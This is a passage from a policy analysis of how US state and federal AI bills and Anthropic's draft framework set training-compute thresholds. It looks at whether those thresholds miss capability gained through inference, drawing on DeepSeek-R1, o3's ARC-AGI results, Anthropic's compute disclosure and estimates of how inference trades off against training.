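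The RAISE Act's amended definition matches California's almost word for word, with the same figure of 10^26, the same list of later training to include, and no cost condition. The analysis of inference is therefore the same as for SB 53. Attempts during reinforcement learning very likely count, it is uncertain whether synthetic data does, and customers' use of the model is outside the definition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that a revenue test also replaced the compute-based test for large developers. A large frontier developer is now one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

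The amendments removed one provision relevant to inference. The National Law Review pointed out that New York's earlier definition explicitly included models made through knowledge distillation. It covered some distilled models because of their parent, even if their own training took far less than 10^26 operations. This avoided the gap in the EU's rules, which leave out the parent model's training compute. The amended definition has no similar provision. Distillation normally produces a separate model, so it would be hard to call it a modification of the parent.

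A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 client alert from the law firm Wiley, lists the office's rulemaking power among the Act's main features and contrasts the Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with California's 15 days. The office may adopt whatever regulations it needs to implement the Act. That probably allows it to specify how developers should count the compute for synthetic data, which would fill a gap in the statute. It probably can't replace the 10^26 figure or add deployment compute, because those changes would rewrite the definition. From January 2028 the office must publish an annual report, in which it can recommend such changes to the legislature.

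The office has more freedom over what covered companies report. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency, which could cover the inference budgets that companies use in their tests. The Act also requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The New York State Legislature left it to large developers to describe in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough. One company might well decide that letting a model work for days instead of minutes qualifies, while another might decide that it doesn't, since the parameters are the same. The question arises only for models that are already past 10^26.

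### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would apply to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and it reuses most of the state laws' wording about what to count.

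Three groups of developers would have duties, and the duties add up as the companies get larger.

| Group | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published risk framework and annual audit |
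| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The federal bill's spending test can cover young companies that the states' revenue test misses. A company with $100 million in revenue over three years and $1 billion in development spending would be large under the federal bill but not under the state laws. The bill's definition of development spending covers training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. It doesn't mention the cost of serving customers, so spending billions on running other people's models would probably not make a company large under the bill.

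The federal bill's compute definition differs from the state laws in a way that could matter for inference. California and New York count compute for "other material modifications", while the federal bill counts compute for any "other substantial modification". The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model "is deployed" that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, such as releasing the model's parameters or adding a new feature. Together, these provisions oddly count compute for changes in deployment toward the 10^26 training threshold.

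This is only a weak argument that the bill counts the compute used to run a model after such a change, for instance after its developer turns it into an agent. As in California, the compute for making a change is separate from the compute for running the changed model. The other items in the list are all training methods. The definition of a substantial modification also applies only to frontier models, which have already passed 10^26, whereas the count has to work for models that may still be below it. The mismatch looks like a drafting mistake, because the definition fits the bill's disclosure rules but the compute count uses the same term. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) doesn't clarify whether running a modified model counts, since it mentions only the original run and any later "substantial modification".

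The definition would be useful in the disclosure rules. All frontier developers would have to publish a transparency report when they deploy a substantially modified model. Raising a model's limit from 10,000 tokens per job to 10 million changes how people can use it, and could easily call for a new risk assessment. The bill would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department, who would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications. If those criteria included larger inference budgets, increasing a model's budget could require a new report, even though the bill's threshold would still be based on training compute.

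The same official could change the compute threshold, but only upwards. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives requires a review at least every two years to determine "whether an increase is warranted". It also tells the Under Secretary to choose a level that covers the models that present catastrophic risk, accounting for advances in algorithms and hardware. These instructions conflict because better algorithms, like extra inference, are a reason to lower the threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations became dangerous because it could use a large amount of inference compute, the Under Secretary would have no power to bring it under the law.

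Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, first for 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. This power would not cover a model below the 10^26 threshold, however capable it was. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, which would leave them little room to fill the gap. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law this provision targets. If the bill passed, only Congress could decide that inference should count towards these duties.

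LegiScan's online record, *US HB9925*, lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill also went to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the 10^25 line

Anthropic (2026) published a proposed policy framework in June, written mainly for the federal government. It would cover developers that develop models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation.

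The framework refers to "training FLOP" but doesn't define the term. Reinforcement learning is part of training by any normal definition, so the attempts a model generates during it probably count. The framework gives even less guidance on synthetic data than the state laws do. The term doesn't cover inference at deployment. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that governments might eventually need a threshold based on capabilities. In the meantime, a government agency would review the criteria for coverage every year.

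On 16 October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" and said it left some of them out (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Press reports give the bill's threshold as 10^25 but don't describe which operations it counts, so the June framework is the best available guide to what Anthropic means by the number.

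Most of the early criticism was about other provisions. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, even though the draft's threshold is ten times lower. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Hashim also objected that the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. This would be a problem for inference too, because if the law didn't specify an inference budget for testing models, the department apparently couldn't add one later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to revise the draft's provisions on overriding state law, which it conceded were "not precise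 enough".

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He argued that smaller developers would find compliance costs harder to absorb, which would help the companies already ahead.

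Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is not much computation any more. Heim and Koessler estimate that such a run costs $7 million, which many startups can afford, and the price should continue to fall. But Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the rules apply only to models above 10^25 from companies that also meet the revenue or spending condition. A startup with $20 million in revenue and $50 million in research spending could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and have no duties under these terms. If a later model passed 10^26, the startup would become a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, because the Act's lowest group has no financial condition, but the duties in that group would be light.

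This reply depends on the draft bill keeping the financial conditions, which seems likely given Cimino's description of it. Neither 24/7 Wall St. nor EconoTimes mentions those conditions when reporting the objection. Because Sacks said "eventually," he could still argue more narrowly that successful startups will grow until the law covers them. But a company with $500 million in annual AI revenue is no longer small, and it can probably afford to test its models. His objection fits the EU's presumption better, since that applies above 10^25 with no financial condition. The comparison with 10^27 is also weaker than it looks, because Kaplan disclosed that some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26.

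With a threshold this low, it is mainly the financial conditions that exclude companies. That brings Anthropic's proposal somewhat closer to regulating companies instead of models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) favoured regulation by company partly because the capabilities of AI systems increasingly depend on the software around a model and "the computing power used to run them".

A lower training threshold can also serve as a rough allowance for inference. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP that does much better with long reasoning would be above Anthropic's threshold but below the one in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. The lower threshold would cover this model without anyone measuring its inference, provided that its developer was large enough. But the allowance is only a factor of ten. In Ord's example, a model's extra inference is worth a thousandfold increase in training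 compute, and such a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be below every threshold here. A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many ordinary models, so the law would rely even more on the financial conditions.

### The US texts compared

The last column is partly interpretation because none of the definitions mentions inference. The table uses the final version of SB 1047, and its last row describes Anthropic's June framework.

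| Text and status | Number | Compute counted | Added conditions | Treatment of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological sequence data | Training, with no list of what to include | None for the model threshold | During training: unclear. At deployment: not counted |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Training or fine-tuning | Cost above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | During training: unclear. At deployment: not counted |
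| SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Attempts in reinforcement learning: very likely counted. Synthetic data: unclear. At deployment: not counted |
| RAISE Act as amended (in force from January 2027) | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Same revenue figure as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act (pending in committee) | 10^26 | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other substantial modification | Revenue and spending tests for the two higher groups | During training: same as SB 53. At deployment: probably not counted, but could trigger new disclosures |
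| Anthropic's framework (draft bill circulated in Congress) | 10^25 | "Training FLOP", undefined | AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion a year | Attempts in reinforcement learning: probably counted. Synthetic data: unclear. At deployment: not counted |

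## Capable models trained below the thresholds

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025. *The Inference Gap*, by Caparelli Piochi, puts R1's training compute at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and notes that the model matched the scores OpenAI had reported for o1. The paper cites R1 as an example of a model that avoids the thresholds by using more inference, and concludes that regulators should govern inference too.

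A model can do well on little training compute for at least three reasons. Its developer may have better data, model designs or training methods, which get more ability out of each training operation. The developer may have used reinforcement learning, which changes the parameters and which the US state laws already count as training. Or the model may reason for longer at deployment, producing more tokens or more attempts with the same parameters. Counting inference at deployment addresses only the third reason.

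The causes are hard to separate because models usually learn to make good use of long reasoning through reinforcement learning. One test is to keep the parameters fixed and reduce the inference budget. If the score falls, the extra inference accounted for the difference.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek built R1 on V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula. If a fifth of R1's compute came after pre-training, as Erben and colleagues estimated, the total is about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold.

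The company's researchers first tried reinforcement learning alone. They gave the base model problems in mathematics and programming, and their software rewarded correct answers in the right format. According to DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 percent to 71.0 percent. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands along the way. This version, R1-Zero, mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek trained R1 itself in four stages:

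1. Researchers fine-tuned the base model on several thousand long worked solutions.
2. They ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.
3. They had the resulting model generate many solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, added about 200,000 examples of writing and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole set.
4. They ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

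The same paper compares R1 with o1 and with V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model from the same pre-training run.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |

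R1 scored twice as high as V3 on the AIME without a larger pre-training run. Reinforcement learning and longer answers both contributed, but their effects can't be separated using these scores because the answers grew longer during training. DeepSeek isolated the effect of additional inference compute in another comparison, where taking the most common of 64 answers from R1-Zero raised its AIME score from 71.0 to 86.7 percent without changing the model's parameters.

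Inference is a much worse explanation of how R1 kept up with o1. Both models reason at length, so unless R1 generates many times more text per problem, they got similar help from inference. In that case, any saving in training compute presumably came from DeepSeek's training methods. OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute, so the size of that saving is uncertain too.

Adding R1's inference compute to its training compute wouldn't have made R1 subject to the law. DeepSeek limited answers in these tests to 32,768 tokens, so each took at most about 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP. That is less than a billionth of the training compute, and about as much as one ordinary answer from the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model in the first section. A rule that converted long reasoning into equivalent training compute might have covered R1, because its training compute was only a factor of 2.9 below 10^25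 FLOP. But the result would depend on the conversion rate, and a much weaker reasoning model with the same training compute and answer length would get the same total.

### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

The best measurement of the effect of inference compute alone comes from OpenAI's o3. OpenAI has not disclosed o3's training compute, so the model may not fall below the thresholds, but its results are often cited as evidence that the thresholds are out of date.

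ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which the test-taker sees a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without long reasoning, scored 5 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the scores of a preview version of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles at two levels of compute.

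| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Dividing the tokens by the attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings. The extra compute therefore went into more attempts, not longer reasoning in each one. Using about 170 times the compute roughly halved the share of puzzles o3 got wrong, from 24.3 to 12.5 percent.

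That 12-point gain is due to inference. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o's 5 percent is harder to explain. The low setting already used hundreds of thousands of tokens on each puzzle, so longer reasoning surely contributed there too. But ARC Prize credited the new model more than the added compute: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." OpenAI had also trained this o3 on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not been able to test a version without that training. High scores didn't strictly require a lot of compute either, since a combination of low-compute programs from a public contest could already solve 81 percent of another private set of the puzzles.

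Even the high setting used far less compute than a training run. If o3 used 100 billion parameters per token (OpenAI hasn't published the number), each puzzle took about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP and all 100 puzzles took 1.1 × 10^21, about a ten-thousandth of the EU threshold.

The cost per puzzle is a poor substitute for a compute figure, because the estimate changed with the price used to calculate it while the number of operations stayed the same. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation first put the high setting at around $3,000 per puzzle, then at possibly $30,000 after deciding that the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time, was a better guide. ARC Prize later switched to the price of o3-pro, which gives the $4,560 in the table.

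OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, which scored 53 percent at its medium setting. By December 2025 the benchmark's organisers had verified a score of 90.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, at $11.64 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher than the o3 preview at about a 390th of the cost, a far bigger difference in cost than any of the repricing. A rule covering models that used as much inference per task as the o3 preview did in 2024 would have applied to the preview but could easily have missed the more capable GPT-5.2 Pro a year later.

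### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Anthropic's disclosure concerns much stronger models than R1 or o3. On 4 December 2026, the day Kaplan published his article on the company's training, Sam McCandlish, its co-founder and chief architect, posted that outsiders often overestimate the compute behind its models. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on both men's statements, most of the Claude models released that year took under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took far less. McCandlish added that this matters for regulation and for efforts to slow AI development.

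*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from McCandlish on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training as well as pre-training. This makes the disclosure more surprising than it would be for pre-training alone, since a large amount of uncounted reinforcement learning can't explain it.

机器之心's detailed account contains no figures for individual models and leaves unclear whether Anthropic counted synthetic data, discarded samples or the training of any parent model used for distillation. A company could leave out synthetic data under one reasonable reading of SB 53, but its total would then be too low under the European Commission's annex.

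"Most" also allows for the strongest models being above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, argued that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP, and guessed that several versions of the smaller Opus used less. Before the disclosure, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had speculated, in a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP. Greenblatt based this on Anthropic's total compute, which is a rough way to estimate one training run, and Anthropic's statement neither confirms the figure nor rules it out.

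The disclosure is mainly a problem for the 10^26 thresholds, since a Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would still be well above the threshold for the EU's presumption. A larger model might make Anthropic a frontier developer under California law, but the law's requirements for individual frontier models would not apply to the smaller one.

Kaplan's explanation is better algorithms. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been fast enough to dominate the growth in capabilities, and that pre-training loss is now a much better guide to a model's abilities than total training compute. Kaplan also thinks that a developer who put no limits on the pace of its internal research might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26. Such a developer would still need a lot of compute for experiments, but a per-model threshold doesn't count it.

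### Separating algorithms from reasoning

Pre-training loss offers a way to check Kaplan's explanation, because developers measure it before any reinforcement learning or long reasoning. If two models have the same loss and one is much more capable, something after pre-training made the difference. Anthropic compared loss with its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models tested on different benchmarks onto one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method for joining the benchmarks together. 机器之心 reproduces these figures from the two companies' charts:

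| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

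OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so the losses in the middle column are comparable only between models from the same company. The index scores may also reflect different inference budgets, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the configurations available to the public.

The index rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 while the loss didn't change, so better pre-training can't explain the gain. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

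The models in these comparisons combine more reinforcement learning with longer reasoning, so the table can't show how much either contributed alone. OpenAI's announcement of o1 comes closer to separating the two, and shows that both improved the model. Besides the gains from extra inference already described, it included a chart, as Ord notes, of o1's mathematics score rising with more reinforcement learning. The Claude figures suggest that post-training also helped without long reasoning. Claude 3.6 Sonnet gained about 3 points over 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic had introduced its extended reasoning mode. The next gain, of almost 8 points, came with 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model to have that mode.

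Pretraining loss also began to fall faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for the evaluation organisation METR and found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Larger training runs could also lower loss, so this doesn't prove that better algorithms were responsible at OpenAI. They are a more natural explanation at Anthropic, where most of the year's models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. OpenAI's capability scores did not speed up nearly as much as its loss did, which makes it difficult to estimate how much an improvement in loss contributes to a model's abilities.

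In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the gains from data and from methods separately. They trained small models with each year's published methods and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the combined reduction is a factor of about 44. A result that took 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP with 2019's data and methods would then take 10^25 with those of 2025, without the newer model producing any extra tokens at deployment. The largest of these experiments used 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than the US thresholds, so the factor could be quite different for frontier models. The results still support Kaplan's view that algorithms alone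 can bring a model under a fixed threshold.

The rival explanation gives reinforcement learning more of the credit. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The dates don't fit perfectly, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration in April 2024, about five months before o1. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the 2024 acceleration happened mostly at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar one, about a doubling, only in late 2025. It suggests that both may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic took up later.

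That suggestion may conflict less with Kaplan's account than it seems to, because "algorithmic progress" can include better recipes for reinforcement learning as well as better pre-training. For regulation, it matters more how much compute the reinforcement learning uses. If it uses a lot, it raises the model's training total and can bring the model over the thresholds in existing laws. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP on post-training for Grok 4, enough to reach the US thresholds almost by itself. An efficient recipe like DeepSeek's adds little to the total and can leave a very capable model below the thresholds.

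Longer reasoning probably accounts for some of the 2026 Claude scores too. Testing one model at several inference budgets would show how much, but the index has only one score for each model. Without such tests, there is no good basis for attributing the low training compute to inference, and Kaplan, who has seen far more of the data than outsiders have, attributes it to something else.

Counting total serving compute could still put these models over a threshold, but as in the first section's worked example, that would depend on how much customers used them, not on why they are capable. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored almost 7 points above the best Claude model on sale, but it had no customers, so customer use would have added nothing to its count.

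## How much training compute extra inference can replace

A model trained just below a legal threshold is more of a concern if its users can make up the difference by running it for longer. This depends on the exchange rate, which is how much extra inference compute improves performance as much as a given increase in training compute. In most published estimates for ordinary language tasks, replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes between one and two orders of magnitude of inference compute. In these estimates, extra inference can replace training only up to a point.

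### Epoch AI's estimate from 2023

The estimate Ord relies on comes from Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), which Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson published a year before OpenAI announced o1. They studied five techniques. Two, training a small model on extra data and pruning (removing the least important parameters), mainly reduce inference compute but require more training compute. The other three use more inference compute to get better results: tree search, as used in AlphaGo Zero, repeated sampling, and chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning.

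For four of the techniques, they fitted curves to results at different levels of training and inference compute, then looked for combinations that performed equally well. They left out chain of thought, the closest of the five to what reasoning models do, because they found too little data on it.

| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
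| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks where checking is cheap and many attempts can run in parallel | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Extra inference could replace only a limited amount of training compute. In the board game Hex, weak programs needed about 40 times more search to make up for ten times less training. Stronger programs needed less extra search, but the trade-off disappeared as play approached perfection. A single technique could usually replace one or two orders of magnitude of training compute. Epoch AI expected combinations of techniques to save two or three at most, except on tasks where answers were easy to check.

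The last row of the table is the least certain. It relies mainly on AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, and on a curve that the researchers extended over twice the range of their data. They had low confidence in it, partly because extra samples eventually stopped helping on a set of easier mathematics problems.

### Ord's example of a thousandfold gain

In the first section's example, 10,000 times more inference replaces a thousandfold increase in training. This roughly matches a rule of thumb in Ord's earlier version of the argument, that each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training. By that rule, 10,000 times more inference is worth about 630 times more pre-training, which makes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP equivalent to one trained with about 6 × 10^26. The underlying evidence put the value of ten times more inference at anywhere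 from 3 to 10 times more pre-training, so the equivalent for the same model could be anywhere from about 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

This calculation assumes that the rate stays the same over the whole increase, but Ord warns that gains often plateau after a few orders of magnitude. Getting past a plateau takes substantial research. Ord expected developers to keep raising the limit, and noted that o3 had used 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. But those are two different models, and the comparison within o3 described earlier covered a factor of only about 170.

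Epoch AI estimates that extra inference can cut training compute a thousandfold only on tasks where answers are easy to check, and that this takes at least 100,000 times more inference. The rate in the example is therefore more favorable to inference than the evidence behind it supports. But Ord's concern doesn't require the rate to hold for most tasks, because someone who wants a model's help with one dangerous project could use an enormous amount of compute on that project alone.

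### Ruiloba Portilla's analysis of recent models

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the idea on newer models as part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which would achieve much less if extra inference could make up for any shortfall in training compute.

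Ruiloba Portilla took each model's scores and token counts from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and matched them with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main analysis used four tests: GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each test, Ruiloba Portilla divided the runs into eight bands by token use and averaged the ten best scores in each band. Other versions of the analysis grouped the models by training compute, in bands half an order of magnitude wide, or by six-month release period.

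Returns diminished in every release period, and scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and generally kept improving up to a larger number. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla concluded that training compute still limits what inference can achieve and that training compute thresholds remain useful. But the analysis doesn't cover repeated sampling with filtering, the technique for which Epoch AI had found the widest range.

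### Checking the headline rate

The headline result is that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. It comes from GPQA Diamond, where models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 percent and models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Those token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude. At a rate of 1.4, the models trained with less compute would have needed about 2.8 million tokens. Both rates are within Epoch AI's range of one to two, so the two analyses still agree after the correction.

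However, a smaller model uses fewer FLOP per token, so token counts alone don't measure compute. Epoch AI found that, as a rule of thumb, compute per token grows with the square root of a model's training compute. A model trained with ten times less compute would then use about 3.2 times less per token. The difference can be smaller for mixture-of-experts models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token.

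| How the rate is calculated | Extra inference | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| As stated in the analysis | 25 times | 1.4 |
| From its token counts | 14.4 times | 1.16 |
| In FLOP, with the gpt-oss difference per token | 10 times | 1.0 |
| In FLOP, with the square-root rule | 4.5 times | 0.7 |

Measured in FLOP, then, replacing training with inference seems to take less compute than the headline figure suggests. But the difference in training compute is uncertain too. The bands are half an order of magnitude wide, so two models whose bands start a factor of ten apart could differ in training compute by anything from about 3 to 30 times. Most of the figures for closed models are also outside estimates, which may be too high. McCandlish says that outside estimates for Anthropic's models often are. If the larger models took less training compute than Ruiloba Portilla assumed, the extra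 tokens made up for a smaller difference, and replacing a full order of magnitude of training compute would take more inference.

The token counts are totals for a whole run of the test. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if each run included every question once, the smaller models used about 8,000 tokens per question and the larger ones about 560. Answers of 560 tokens look like those of ordinary chat models, while answers of 8,000 tokens suggest a reasoning model. The comparison may therefore be between small models trained to reason with reinforcement learning and large models without that training. If so, some of the improvement attributed to inference came from the reinforcement learning.

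### Selection effects and release dates

Each point on the curves in this analysis averages the best models in one token band, and the best models may differ from band to band. The curves can therefore plateau even if no single model would as its budget grows. If one band contains 100 runs and another contains 12, the ten best of the 100 will tend to score higher than the ten best of the 12, even if tokens make no difference. The models that write the most may also do so because they are inefficient or struggling with the questions. Finally, scores can't exceed 100 percent, so any curve has to flatten once the best models have nearly solved the test.

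Release dates complicate the comparison of training compute. If the models with more training compute were also newer on average, some of their advantage came from better data and methods. Ten times more training compute alone would then be worth less than 14 times more tokens. Small models trained on the outputs of a much larger one would bias the result the other way. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that there are too few runs to separate the models by training compute, token use and release period at once.

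The two gpt-oss models avoid much of this problem because OpenAI released them on the same day. The larger one scored higher at every token budget. Ruiloba Portilla also compared each model's scores at low and high reasoning effort to measure how much it gained from more tokens. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. Each of these gains is estimated from only two scores, so the exact ratios may not mean much.

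The larger model generally gained more than the smaller one from extra tokens on the harder tests. This suggests that inference replaces training least effectively on hard tasks, because small models would find it hardest to catch up there. Ruiloba Portilla infers the opposite, that inference replaces training "most effectively on harder, longer-horizon tasks".

### Longer budgets for agents

These plateaus appeared at a few thousand tokens per question, so they are weak evidence about agents that use millions of tokens on a job. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied much larger budgets. It kept each model fixed and allowed between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, including the text the model read. When the context filled up, a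 summary replaced the older material. Models could also submit another answer after a wrong one. For five of the seven tests, the table compares the usual budgets with the larger ones.

| Test | Increase in token budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
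| SWE-Bench Pro (real software problems) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gain on TerminalBench was small partly because scores started high, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. All ten models that AISI tested on a set of hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. The FrontierMath result is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers used only 12 problems, so each problem accounts for more than 8 percentage points of the score.

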